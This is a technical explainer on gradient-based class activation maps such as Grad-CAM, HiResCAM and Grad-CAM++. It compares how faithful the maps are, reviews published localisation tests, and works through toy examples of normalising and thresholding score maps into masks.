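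Negating the gradients before step 4 recovers what the ReLU removed, here 4 on the head and 1 on the body (before dividing by Z). Selvaraju and colleagues call such a map a counterfactual explanation, because removing what it highlights should make the network more confident in the class.

The Grad-CAM paper justifies the ReLU by arguing that cells with negative values probably belong to other objects. In its ImageNet tests, removing the ReLU raised the top-1 localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98%. Such a large effect is surprising, because the researchers drew boxes around cells above 15% of the map's maximum, which already excludes negative cells. The cause may be how the software rescales the map. If it sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, then in a map that runs from −8 to 8, cells with a value of 0 end up at 0.5, well above the 0.15 cut-off.

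Discarding negative gradients during backpropagation raised the error even more, to 83.95%. Negative gradients evidently help separate one class from another, even though the final map shows only positive totals.

### The original tests

Selvaraju and colleagues first measured localisation on ImageNet's validation images with an unmodified VGG-16. They drew a box around the largest highlighted region for each predicted class. As in the tests of CAM, a guess counted as correct only if both the class and the box were right. They compared Grad-CAM with CAM on the retrained version of VGG-16, with a method based on gradients at the pixels, and with c-MWP, which passes a probability-like signal from the class back through the layers. The fourth column here follows from their figures:

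| Method | Top-1 classification error | Top-1 localisation error | Correct box, given the right class | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 30.38% | 56.51% | 62.5% | 46.41% |
| CAM | 33.40% | 57.20% | 64.3% | 45.14% |
| Pixel gradients | 30.38% | 61.12% | 55.8% | 51.46% |
| c-MWP | 30.38% | 70.92% | 41.8% | 63.04% |

Grad-CAM's lead of 0.7 points over CAM in the top-1 test comes from better classification. Among the photographs each network classified correctly, CAM's box was right slightly more often, and CAM also had the lower top-5 error. The test supports the claim that Grad-CAM can locate objects about as well as CAM without retraining the network.

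Oh and Noh found a larger gap in CAM's favour. With VGG-16 and the right class given, CAM's box was correct for 59.5% of the photographs and Grad-CAM's for 49.0%. But such comparisons also depend on the networks. They report that CAM led by more than six points on ResNet-50 in the top-1 test, although the two methods should agree on a standard ResNet-50, which ends in pooling and one linear layer. The classification accuracies were 73.9% for CAM and 69.0% for Grad-CAM, so the two methods evidently ran on different trained networks.

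The second test was a variant of the pointing game. In the usual version, the method computes a map for an object class known to be in the photograph and scores a hit if the map's highest point lies on an object of that class. Selvaraju and colleagues instead computed maps for the network's five most likely classes, some of which might be absent, and rejected a class if its map's maximum was below a threshold. Correctly rejecting an absent class also counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%.

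This version penalises a method for producing a confident map of an object that isn't in the photograph, which the usual version doesn't do. However, the combined score doesn't separate correct rejections from correct pointing, so a method could do well mainly by rejecting classes, especially in photographs with only one or two kinds of object. A hit also requires only one point on the object, so it is weak evidence that the rest of the map would make a good mask.

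In their third test, which measured faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of each image in turn, as Qiu did, and compared the changes in the class score with the map. Over 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP and 0.208 for CAM. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the earlier methods.

A correlation of 0.254 is low, since 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Many patches that mattered to the score must have ranked low in the map, or the reverse. The occlusion results are also an imperfect standard because they depend on patch size. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 the best compromise between sharp and smooth results. Agreement also varies between networks. Selvaraju and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 for a network that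 answers questions about images.

### A cat that the network no longer predicts

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM on an adversarial image, a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat with tiny changes designed to make a network misclassify it. VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" a probability of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat, and the map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

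That reading is reasonable for locating the cat, although it rests on very few images. The last feature maps must still have contained a usable pattern for "tiger cat" at the cat's position. But the map depends only on the cat's logit, which doesn't determine the prediction by itself and was about 37 lower than the airliner's here. In the duck grid, adding a class "airliner" with a logit of 25 lowers the duck's probability from about 75% to roughly one in ten billion but leaves its Grad-CAM map unchanged.

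Normalising the map also hides how strong the evidence was, because the highest cell becomes 1 whether its raw value was 8 or 0.008. A normalised map shows where the evidence for a cat would lie, but not whether it decided the prediction. Computing the map from the probability would not solve this, because normalisation would stretch even a very faint map to the same range. The pointing game with rejection avoids the problem by using the map's maximum before normalisation.

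Someone checking the network's answer would look at the map for "airliner", not the one for "tiger cat". In the 2019 revision, Selvaraju and colleagues note that the maps for "airliner" and for the second most likely class, "space shuttle", seemed to highlight the background. Lerma and Lucas note more generally that Grad-CAM seems good at locating an object of a given class, but that this doesn't necessarily explain the network's output. The cat map could be a useful starting point for a mask if we already know the photograph contains a cat, but it doesn't explain why the network predicted an airliner.

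## Choosing among the later gradient-based maps

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight for the whole image, the average of the channel's gradients. If the gradients differ from cell to cell, the map can highlight the wrong cells. Suppose a network has one channel and two cells, both with an activation of 2, and its logit is three times the first activation minus the second, or 3 · 2 − 2 = 4. The gradients are 3 and −1, which average to 1, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a value of 2. But the second cell counts against the class, and setting its activation to zero would raise the logit from 4 to 6.

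Grad-CAM's two values do add up to 4, so a correct total doesn't guarantee that the parts are right. With activations of 3 and 1, the total is also wrong, because the logit is 8 but the Grad-CAM values are 3 and 1, which add up to 4.

*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) points out that Grad-CAM can also give credit to a cell that has no effect on the score. If the second gradient were 0 instead of −1, the average gradient would be 1.5, and with activations of 2, both cells would get a value of 3.

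### HiResCAM and its guarantee

HiResCAM skips the averaging. Write g_k(x,y) for the gradient ∂S_c/∂f_k(x,y). Each activation is multiplied by its own gradient, and the products are added up over the channels:

H_c(x,y) = Σ_k g_k(x,y) f_k(x,y)

For the two cells with activations of 2, this gives 6 and −2, which add up to 4 and have the right signs. HiResCAM takes no more computation than Grad-CAM, which computes the same gradients before averaging them.

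Draelos and Carin introduced the method in November 2020 in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Their guarantee covers networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps. Such a layer can have a separate weight for every cell of every channel, so the logit is

S_c = Σ_xy Σ_k w_k^c(x,y) f_k(x,y) + b_c

The gradient for each activation is its weight, so H_c(x,y) equals the inner sum for cell (x,y). The map therefore shows each cell's contribution to the last layer's sum, and these contributions add up to the logit minus the bias. Grad-CAM replaces a channel's weights with their average, a number the network never uses. CAM is the special case in which each channel has the same weight in every cell.

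Draelos and Carin say that HiResCAM highlights only the locations the model used, which is true of cells in the last grid but not of pixels, because each cell has a wide receptive field.

The guarantee also doesn't cover earlier layers or networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, because the logit is not a weighted sum of the activations in those cases. In the earlier example where the ripple channel's effect on the duck logit levelled off, HiResCAM would leave the water blank, as Grad-CAM did, because the gradient there is zero. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* proposes averaging the gradients while the features grow from a blank baseline to their actual values. The ripples would then affect the logit during the first half of that growth but not the second, so the water would get 0.5, which is exactly how much the logit drops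 when the water is erased. This requires computing the gradients many times per image.

### What Draelos and Carin measured

Draelos and Carin adapted a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer without global average pooling, so that the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps could differ. They trained both networks on image labels from PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object. Then they measured how far each map was from the amounts that the last layer adds up to get a class score. Grad-CAM deviated from these amounts for every class. HiResCAM's distance was zero, which the proof already guaranteed because those amounts are the HiResCAM map.

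They also thresholded the maps and compared them with human-drawn masks, using the best threshold for each method, class and network. Grad-CAM's mean IoU was slightly higher than HiResCAM's, at 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. The gap varied by class. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM scored higher for people (29.4% against 23.5%), while HiResCAM scored higher for trains (43.0% against 41.5%).

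Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps. For most classes, they judged Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they chose the Grad-CAM highlight as bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM highlight in 14%, but for potted plants the figures were 22% and 68%. Draelos and Carin suggest, based on a worked example, that Grad-CAM's averaging puts more emphasis on a few channels that happen to cover more of the object. If so, Grad-CAM may be the better starting point for a mask because it is less faithful.

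The extra spread can also mislead. In chest CT scans, HiResCAM placed the evidence for two lung abnormalities in the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for the same network. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might wrongly conclude that the network relied on areas outside the lungs and reject it.

### Other ways to weight the channels

Most later methods keep the same basic recipe. They multiply each activation by a weight, add up the products over the channels, and apply a ReLU to the total. They differ in the weight:

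| Method | Weight of channel k at cell (x,y) | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Mean of g_k over all cells | One forward and one backward pass |
| HiResCAM | g_k(x,y) | Same |
| XGrad-CAM | Σ_xy g_k f_k, divided by Σ_xy f_k | Same |
| LayerCAM | ReLU(g_k(x,y)) | Same |
| Grad-CAM++ | Σ_xy a_k · ReLU(g_k), with a_k defined below | Same |
| Score-CAM | Based on the class score after masking the image with f_k | One forward pass per channel |
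| Eigen-CAM | Entry k of the first principal component of the activations | One forward pass |

*Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) introduced XGrad-CAM to satisfy two requirements as nearly as possible. The map should add up to the class score, and removing a channel should lower the score by that channel's total in the map. XGrad-CAM therefore weights each channel by an average of its gradients that counts a gradient more where the channel is more active. This corrects the balance between channels, because each channel's total then equals its total in HiResCAM. But XGrad-CAM still spreads that total within the channel in proportion to the activations, so it doesn't correct the positions. In the first two-cell example, its weight is (6 − 2)/4 = 1, so it marks both cells equally, as Grad-CAM does.

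Grad-CAM maps also don't add up to the score in networks that label every pixel. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025) traces this to the same averaging step in a version of Grad-CAM for segmentation.

In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues wanted sharper outlines than the last layer's grid allows. They looked for a weighting that also works at earlier layers, where the grid is finer, and combined the maps from several layers. LayerCAM weights each activation by the gradient at its own cell and sets negative gradients to zero, which hides evidence against the class. The earlier "boat" class has weight 1 on ripples and −1 on duck-like shapes. Suppose a cell at the duck's waterline has a ripple activation of 3 and a duck activation of 4. CAM gives this cell 3 − 4 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. LayerCAM drops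 the −4 and shows the cell as brightly as open water.

Cai argues that the ReLU belongs only after the sum over channels, and derives this from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for fairly dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the cells and the payoff is the class score, so a cell's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score when the cells join in random order. If a linear function approximates the score, a cell adds the same amount whenever it joins: its gradient times its activation, summed over channels. HiResCAM then gives each cell its Shapley value, and only this total can show whether the cell raised or lowered the class score.

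Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds a correction for curvature. If a logit were F², where F is an activation, gradient times activation would give 2F², twice the true amount, and the correction would bring it back to F². The improvement on real networks was small. On ResNet-50, a combined score for map quality rose from 78.64 to 78.77, and computing all the maps took 40 minutes instead of 30.

Score-CAM computes its channel weights without gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, multiplies the image by it, and runs the network on the result. A softmax over the channels then turns the class scores into weights. As *IS-CAM* (2020) notes, this requires access only to the activations and the output scores, so it works even where gradients are unavailable. Score-CAM took over 32 hours in Cai's comparison. Softmax weights are never negative, so a channel that counts against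 the class still adds to the class's map, but with a smaller weight.

Eigen-CAM computes its map without using a class. *Benchmarking Class Activation Map Methods for Explainable Brain Hemorrhage Classification* (2025) describes it as a projection of the activations onto their first principal component, the combination of channels that captures the largest share of their overall strength. In the duck grid, the squared activations add up to 17 for the duck-shape channel and 27 for the ripple channel, and no cell activates both. The first component is therefore the ripple channel alone, provided the channel means aren't subtracted first. Eigen-CAM would highlight the water and leave the duck blank, whether we asked about "duck", "boat" or "airliner". It may outline the object well in a photograph with one prominent object, but it can't show why the network preferred one class to another.

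### When the choice makes no difference

When the chosen feature maps go straight into global average pooling, the logit depends on each activation only through its channel's mean F_k. Each channel's gradient is therefore the same in every cell, as in the earlier comparison of Grad-CAM with CAM. Averaging these equal gradients, with or without weights, doesn't change their value, so Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps. If one linear layer follows the pooling, all three also match CAM up to a constant factor. If several layers with ReLUs follow, the three maps still agree with one another but may no longer account for the whole logit, so agreement between variants is poor evidence that a map is faithful.

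*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found very similar Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps on MobileNetV2 and attributed this to the small 7×7 grid. But a standard MobileNetV2 has global average pooling right after that grid, so the maps would match at any grid size. Without the pooling, they can disagree on a grid of just two cells, as in the first example.

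The choice of layer also has to be exact. Cai points out that "the last convolutional layer" is usually not the layer just before the pooling, because a normalisation layer and a ReLU come in between. In the duck grid, the ReLU alone can change the Grad-CAM map. Before the ReLU, the duck-shape channel has a nonzero gradient only in its two active cells, and the ripple channel only in its three. Averaging over all nine cells therefore shrinks the duck weight to 2/9 of its value after the ReLU, and the ripple weight to 3/9. If the values that the ReLU removes are close to zero, each water cell in the Grad-CAM map rises from 0.375 to 0.56 of the head's value, so a threshold of 0.5 would now include the water. HiResCAM's map stays the same, because the ReLU doesn't change the activation or its gradient in active cells, and their product is zero everywhere else.

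XGrad-CAM is more fragile here because it divides by a channel's total activation. If the duck-shape channel had −0.7 in each of its seven inactive cells, its total would be 5 − 4.9 = 0.1, and its weight would be 50 times too large. This may explain a result of Cai's on ResNet-50. Cai dimmed each photograph everywhere except where the map was bright and recorded how much the predicted class's probability dropped, on average:

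| Weighting | Layer before pooling | Last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 13.8% | 16.9% |
| HiResCAM | 13.8% (same map) | 18.0% |
| XGrad-CAM | 13.8% (same map) | 40.0% |
| Random weights | 67.4% | 67.9% |

A smaller drop is better, although the measure favours large maps because they leave more of the photograph visible. For Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, choosing the wrong layer did more harm than choosing the wrong method. Differences between variants can be much larger on other data. On colonoscopy images, *endoExplain* (Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco, 2026) found the map's peak outside the lesion in 4.1% to 62.2% of cases, depending on the variant.

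### Testing Grad-CAM++ the same way

Grad-CAM++ was meant to help when a photograph shows several objects of the same class, or when different channels respond to them. A plain average, its designers argued, ignores that some cells matter more than others. Their solution was to give each positive gradient its own coefficient. In the simplified form used by most software, this is

a_k(x,y) = 1 / (2 + g_k(x,y) · Σ_uv f_k(u,v))

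where the sum runs over all cells (u,v) of the channel. The coefficient is 0 where the gradient is 0.

When a layer feeds into global average pooling and a linear layer, g_k is w_k^c/Z everywhere, so the sum in the denominator becomes w_k^c F_k and the channel's weight becomes ReLU(w_k^c)/(2 + w_k^c F_k). Grad-CAM++ therefore does not reduce to CAM even here. It discards channels with negative weights and scales down positive weights more for channels that add more to the logit. In the duck grid, the weights are 0.64 for duck shapes and 0.33 for ripples, which raises the water only from 0.375 to 0.39 of the head's value.

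The turning down should be weaker still in a real network, because hundreds or thousands of channels share the logit. w_k^c F_k is therefore usually tiny compared with 2, and the coefficients are all close to 1/2. Normalising the map removes this constant factor, so Grad-CAM++ becomes nearly the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. LayerCAM also computes this at this layer. Cai's results on ResNet-50 fit this well, with an average drop of 14.27% for Grad-CAM++ and 14.26% for LayerCAM.

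Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, reached the same conclusion for VGG-16, which has no global average pooling. Over 10,000 photographs, the nonzero coefficients clustered around 1/2. For one photograph they examined closely, most lay between 0.48 and 0.53. The exceptions can distort the map, because the denominator can come close to zero and make a coefficient very large in magnitude. The most extreme was about −1.4 million.

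Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation. It starts from one equation per class with a separate unknown coefficient for every cell and channel, which has infinitely many solutions. It then arrives at a single solution by differentiating as if the coefficients were constants. They compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides and concluding that α = 2x, when the answer is α = x.

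Grad-CAM++ often scores better than Grad-CAM in published comparisons, possibly because it removes negative gradients. Removing them may well help the map cover an object, but it makes the map less specific to the class. To illustrate how Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM can go wrong, Cai computed maps for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, on a photograph of a cat and a dog. This was the network's least likely class, so a good explanation should not highlight either animal. Cai regards both methods as good at finding the foreground but unreliable as explanations.

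### Which map for which network

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on such methods and concluded that no single ranking is possible, because faithfulness, computational efficiency and spatial detail trade off against one another. The choice still depends largely on the network's architecture.

For a standard ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet or EfficientNet, the sensible default is Grad-CAM or CAM at the output that feeds the pooling. HiResCAM would give the same map there. In a ResNet, this is the output of the whole last block, because the output of its last convolution doesn't include what the shortcut connection adds. The code is also worth checking, because Lerma and Lucas found implementations labelled Grad-CAM that use only positive gradients.

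HiResCAM is the clear choice for explaining a network that flattens its last feature maps into one fully connected layer. For VGG-16 and other networks with several fully connected layers, none of these methods has a guarantee. In Cai's results for VGG-16, the average drop was 20.4% for XGrad-CAM, 22.4% for Grad-CAM++, 22.7% for Grad-CAM and 25.1% for HiResCAM, but the order changed on other measures. For these networks, it makes more sense to compare two or three variants than to rely on one, and to test any region where they disagree by changing the image.

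LayerCAM at an earlier layer can be useful when a finer outline matters more than faithfulness. Jiang and colleagues report that it works reliably across layers, but *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, 2021) reports that gradient-based maps are noisy at intermediate layers. It attributes the noise to shattered gradients, which change erratically between similar inputs in deep networks. A sharp edge in such a map could therefore be an object's outline or noise, and we can't tell which by enlarging the map.

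Transformers need more care, because their patch activations, called tokens, mix information across the image. The Swin Transformer averages its tokens before a linear layer, so the same algebra applies there and Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM coincide. When Cai computed the maps further back, at the first normalisation layer of the last block, most of the methods did no better than random channel weights. Some other transformers predict the class from one extra token, without using the final patch tokens. The gradients of those patch tokens are zero, so any gradient-based map at the last layer is blank, and the map has to be computed at the input of the last attention step or earlier.

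Even a map that divides up the logit exactly may misrepresent where in the photograph the evidence came from. In Karjauv's tests of two networks with attention, the right class scored highest in at least one cell outside the object's box in 89% of images for Swin and 90% for MaxViT. When Karjauv covered the object, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. For a ResNet-50, they fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%. Much of what looked like background evidence in the transformers had therefore come from the object. Before concluding that such a network uses the water around a boat, we should cover the boat and check whether the water cells still score highly.

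## Turning a score map into a mask

To turn a score map into a mask, software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, normalises the values, and marks every pixel at or above a threshold τ as foreground. To get a box instead, people usually keep the largest connected region and draw a rectangle around it. None of these steps uses the photograph's colours or edges, so the outline depends only on the coarse grid and the choices described below.

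### Enlarging the grid

Bilinear interpolation places each grid value at the centre of its cell and blends linearly between neighbouring centres. Suppose each cell of the duck grid covers 32×32 pixels. The head has a normalised value of 1 and the sky above it has 0, so the value falls from 1 to 0 over the 32 pixels between the two centres. Wherever the duck's real outline is, the edge of the mask lies exactly on the border between the cells at τ = 0.5 and almost 10 pixels further up, in the sky cell, at τ = 0.2.

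Thresholding the map before enlarging it would give a mask made of squares 32 pixels wide, which would look crude but show the map's real resolution.

Researchers differ on whether to normalise the map before or after enlarging it. *ProBAG* (2026), a method for labelling tissue types in microscope images, normalises first, while *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026), a study of brain-tumour scans, enlarges first. With linear interpolation the order hardly matters, because each interpolated value is a weighted average, and applying the same rescaling before or after averaging gives the same result. The only difference is that the enlarged map's maximum can be very slightly lower than the grid's.

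### Normalising each map

Choe and colleagues note that the highest and lowest scores differ vastly from one photograph to another. A fixed cut-off on the raw scores might therefore mark a whole boat in one photograph and nothing in the next. There are two common ways to put the maps on the same scale, where s is a cell's score:

- Max normalisation: s / max
- Min-max normalisation: (s − min) / (max − min)

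Max and min-max normalisation give the same result for the duck grid because its lowest score is 0. If the top-left sky cell contained part of a sail and scored −4 for "duck", max normalisation would leave all the other values unchanged. Min-max normalisation would add 4 to every score and divide by 12, raising the empty sky and the tail from 0 to 0.33. At τ = 0.2, the mask would then grow from five cells to eight, leaving out only the sail cell.

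Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) found in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that this happens in practice. A fair number of maps have one exceptionally low region, so min-max normalisation raises everything else so much that the box covers nearly the whole image. In one of their tests on bird photographs, almost every map with a minimum below −0.07 failed. With the best threshold for each rule, switching from min-max to max normalisation raised CAM's box accuracy from 62.4% to 63.5% on ImageNet and from 61.1% to 62.4% on the bird photographs, averaged over three networks and three IoU requirements.

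Their own rule subtracts a percentile of the map instead of its minimum, then rescales the map so that its maximum is 1. This raised the two figures to 64.2% and 64.3%. The best percentile ranged from 25 to 35 on ImageNet and from 45 to 60 on the birds, and they needed annotated images to find it. On OpenImages, a third photo dataset, plain max normalisation worked best.

Grad-CAM largely avoids this problem because its ReLU removes negative values before normalisation. This also supports the earlier suspicion that rescaling caused the large increase in error when Selvaraju and colleagues left out the ReLU.

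Because both kinds of normalisation set the highest cell to 1, any threshold up to 1 produces some foreground, even if the class is absent. The only exception is a map with no positive evidence, such as a Grad-CAM map that is zero everywhere. In the earlier two-class example, "boat" had weight 1 on ripples and 0 on duck shapes, so its map for the duck photograph is 3 on each water cell and 0 elsewhere. After normalisation, every threshold above 0 labels the whole row of water as boat.

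*ProBAG* uses the image labels to remove the maps of absent classes. This works for labelled training images, but a new photograph has no labels, so you have to rely on the classifier's prediction or the raw scores. The brain-tumour study normalises the map of each block of a scan separately before reassembling the blocks into a whole brain, so a block with faint evidence for a class can look as bright as one with strong evidence.

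### Where to cut

Most later methods kept thresholds close to the 20% used by Zhou and colleagues or the 15% used by Selvaraju and colleagues, but they did not all normalise the scores in the same way. Choe and colleagues compared the papers and code of several methods that train classifiers to produce wider maps, including CutMix, which pastes patches of other photographs into the training images; ADL, which hides high-scoring regions during training; and SPG, which uses the network's own maps as extra training targets.

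| Method | Normalisation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | Max | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM | Max, after the ReLU | 0.15 |
| CutMix | Max in the paper, min-max in the code | 0.15 |
| ADL | Min-max in the code | 0.2 in the code, but varies with the network |
| SPG | Min-max in the code | Grid search |

Another method uses a threshold chosen by looking at a few results, and others use settings tuned on the test images. Choe and colleagues object that such tuning uses information about where the objects are, which a method trained only on image labels is supposed to do without. Zhou and colleagues' combination of tight and loose boxes is a mild case, adopted because it helped on the validation images.

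A fixed threshold can also favor some methods over others. Choe and colleagues found that the best threshold differs greatly between datasets and networks. In their example image of a duck, the CAM peaks sharply on the face, while two later methods spread the score over the body. The later methods can look better at a fixed threshold, but the boxes were of similar quality when each method used its best threshold.

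Choe and colleagues therefore set aside 5 to 25 annotated images per class for tuning. They also trained a simple network directly on these images, and on average it located objects better than CAM on all three datasets. On OpenImages, for example, it scored 66.4 to CAM's 60.5 on a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold. People who have enough annotated images to tune τ properly should probably consider training on them instead.

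Another option is to keep a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring pixels. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco kept the top 20% in one of their tests on colonoscopy images. Normalisation then has no effect, because it doesn't change the ranking of the pixels. But every mask has the same area, whatever the size of the lesion. If a lesion fills 5% of the image, keeping the top 20% gives an IoU of at most 5/20 = 0.25, even with a perfect ranking. If it fills 60%, the limit is 20/60, or about 0.33. The rule also marks the same area when there is no lesion.

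### Cutting the duck grid

The duck's true mask is the middle row, which contains the tail, body and head. After normalisation, the head has a value of 1, each water cell 0.375, the body 0.25, and the tail and sky 0.

| Threshold | Mask | Overlap with the duck | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Head, body and three water cells | 2 cells | 2/6 = 1/3 |
| 0.3 | Head and three water cells | 1 cell | 1/6 |
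| 0.5 | Head | 1 cell | 1/3 |

The only other mask a threshold can produce is the whole image, at τ = 0, and its IoU is 3/9 = 1/3. No threshold gives an IoU above 1/3, because the water scores higher than the body.

If the water weight is 0, the head keeps its 8 points, the body keeps its 2, and every other cell scores 0. At τ = 0.2, the mask covers the head and body, with an IoU of 2/3. At τ = 0.3, it covers only the head, with an IoU of 1/3. This time, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 doubles the IoU, but no threshold can separate the tail from the sky, because both score 0.

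A bad mask can come from a bad threshold or from a bad ranking of the cells, such as one that puts water above a duck's body. Changing the threshold only helps with the first problem. Max and min-max normalisation don't help with the second, because both keep the cells of a photograph in the same order. If we have the true mask, we can tell the two problems apart by trying every threshold. If even the best threshold gives a poor mask, the ranking is wrong or the grid is too coarse.

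A threshold that varies within the image could work despite a wrong ranking. *AutoThreshold* (2026), a study of converting soft masks to binary ones, distinguishes a single threshold for the whole image from one per region or one per pixel. In the original duck grid, a threshold of 0.2 in the middle row and 0.5 in the bottom row would keep the head and body and drop the water. But we would already have to know which row was water to choose those values.

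### Keeping one region and drawing a box

Keeping only the largest connected region removes stray specks, but it assumes that the photograph contains one object and that this object is the largest thing highlighted. If two ducks are some distance apart, the mask loses one. If a single duck were flying in the top row, with empty sky between it and the water, the largest region at τ = 0.3 would be the row of water. The mask would then lose the duck's head, which has the highest score in the image. Choe and colleagues dropped the assumption in the later version of their benchmark, which draws a box around every region and uses the one that best matches the true box.

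Drawing a box around a mask can hide the mask's mistakes. In the original duck grid, the mask at τ = 0.3 consists of the head and the three water cells. The smallest box around it covers the six cells of the two lower rows, and the true box is the middle row. The IoU of the two boxes is 3/6 = 0.5, which meets the usual requirement for a correct box, but the IoU of the mask itself is only 1/6. The box includes the body and tail, which the mask missed, so good box accuracy doesn't mean the masks are good.

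### Three faults in the CAM pipeline

Many researchers have changed how they train classifiers to stop CAM from concentrating on distinctive parts, such as an animal's head. Bae, Noh and Kim (2020), in *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, argue that the feature maps already contain much of the missing information about the rest of the object and that three steps in the usual pipeline lose it.

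The first fault is that global average pooling leads to large weights for channels with small active areas. In their example, one channel responds to a bird's head and another to its body. Their highest activations are similar, at 64.7 and 59.2. But the head is small, so its channel has a mean of only 2.5, compared with 9.9 for the body. The two channels turn out to be about equally useful for recognising the bird. For them to add about the same amount to the logit, the classifier has to learn a weight of 0.04 for the head and 0.01 for the body:

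- Head: 0.04 · 2.5 = 0.100
- Body: 0.01 · 9.9 = 0.099

CAM applies these weights to the individual cells. The head then peaks at 0.04 · 64.7 = 2.59 and the body at 0.01 · 59.2 = 0.59. If the two channels don't overlap, the brightest point of the body reaches only 23% of the maximum, so a threshold of 20% removes most of the body and one of 25% removes all of it.

This map accounts for the logit correctly. The head and body contribute equally, but the head's contribution is concentrated in fewer cells. That is a problem only if we want the map to show the bird's extent. To correct it, Bae and colleagues average each channel over its active cells only, which gives the head and body similar means and therefore similar weights. This requires retraining the network.

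The second fault is that channels with negative weights for a class can be active on the object itself, not just away from it. For example, a channel that responds to cats' bodies may also respond to a dog's body, because the two look alike. Its negative weight for "dog" then lowers the score of the dog's body and leaves only the head. Bae and colleagues compared maps made only from positively weighted channels with maps made only from negatively weighted ones, and found that the two kinds overlapped the objects' boxes to almost the same degree.

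Bae and colleagues address this by setting negative weights to zero when they compute the map. The map then no longer adds up to the logit and, as with Grad-CAM++, becomes less specific to the class. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, for example, the negative weights keep the cat out of the dog's map. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that their method works better when a photograph contains only one object.

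The third fault is using the maximum as the reference for the threshold. Channels often peak in the same small area, so the maximum is much higher than the scores on the rest of the object. Bae and colleagues instead set the threshold at 35% of the map's 90th percentile. In their comparison, a threshold at 20% of the maximum kept 23% of the pixels in a sharply peaked map and 40% in a flatter one, while their rule kept about 35% in both. Their rule may fail for small objects, because if an object fills less than a tenth of the image, the 90th percentile can easily be a background score.

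They tested each remedy with VGG-16, giving the network the right class and counting boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5:

| Change to the pipeline | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 59.7% |
| Averaging over active cells | 64.1% | 62.4% |
| No negative weights | 64.3% | 60.4% |
| Percentile instead of maximum | 65.9% | 62.1% |
| All three | 80.7% | 62.7% |

The remedies help much more with the birds. Bae and colleagues suggest this is because all the birds have feathers and wings, so only small parts distinguish one species from another.

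The gain from the percentile rule may come mostly from a better choice of threshold. When Kim and colleagues used the best threshold for each rule, the percentile rule did slightly worse than min-max normalisation on the birds (60.2% against 61.1%) and clearly worse on OpenImages, though it still helped on ImageNet.

*Revisiting Class Activation Mapping for Learning from Imperfect Data* (Bae, Noh and colleagues, 2020), a shorter paper on the same remedies, supports the same conclusion. It scores masks on ImageNet by the highest IoU that any threshold achieves. Adding the percentile rule raised this score only from 0.546 to 0.556. Removing negative weights then raised it to 0.588, and changing the pooling raised it to 0.637. The percentile rule's smaller gain makes sense, because the rule only moves the threshold, while the other two remedies can change the ranking of the pixels.

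### One threshold for every photograph

Most projects that make pseudo-masks use one threshold for the whole dataset. Lee, Kim and Shim (2022), in *Threshold Matters in WSSS*, used the true masks of the PASCAL VOC 2012 training images to find the best threshold for each image. The best thresholds varied widely, even among photographs of dogs, and were often far from the usual global value of 0.15. The spread was similar on COCO, a larger dataset. For dining tables, the best threshold was usually much lower than 0.15 because one part of the table tends to score extremely high. For televisions, it varied so much that the researchers considered any single value meaningless. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization* (2025) also reports that the best threshold varies from image to image.

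Lee and colleagues argue that the right threshold varies between images because global average pooling lets very different maps produce the same logit. Only a low threshold recovers a whole boat if the scores are very high on the bow and faint on the rest of the hull, but the threshold has to be high if moderate scores spread onto the water. Some of their masks at a threshold of 0.15 were too large, so the common complaint that CAM covers too little of the object describes only part of the problem.

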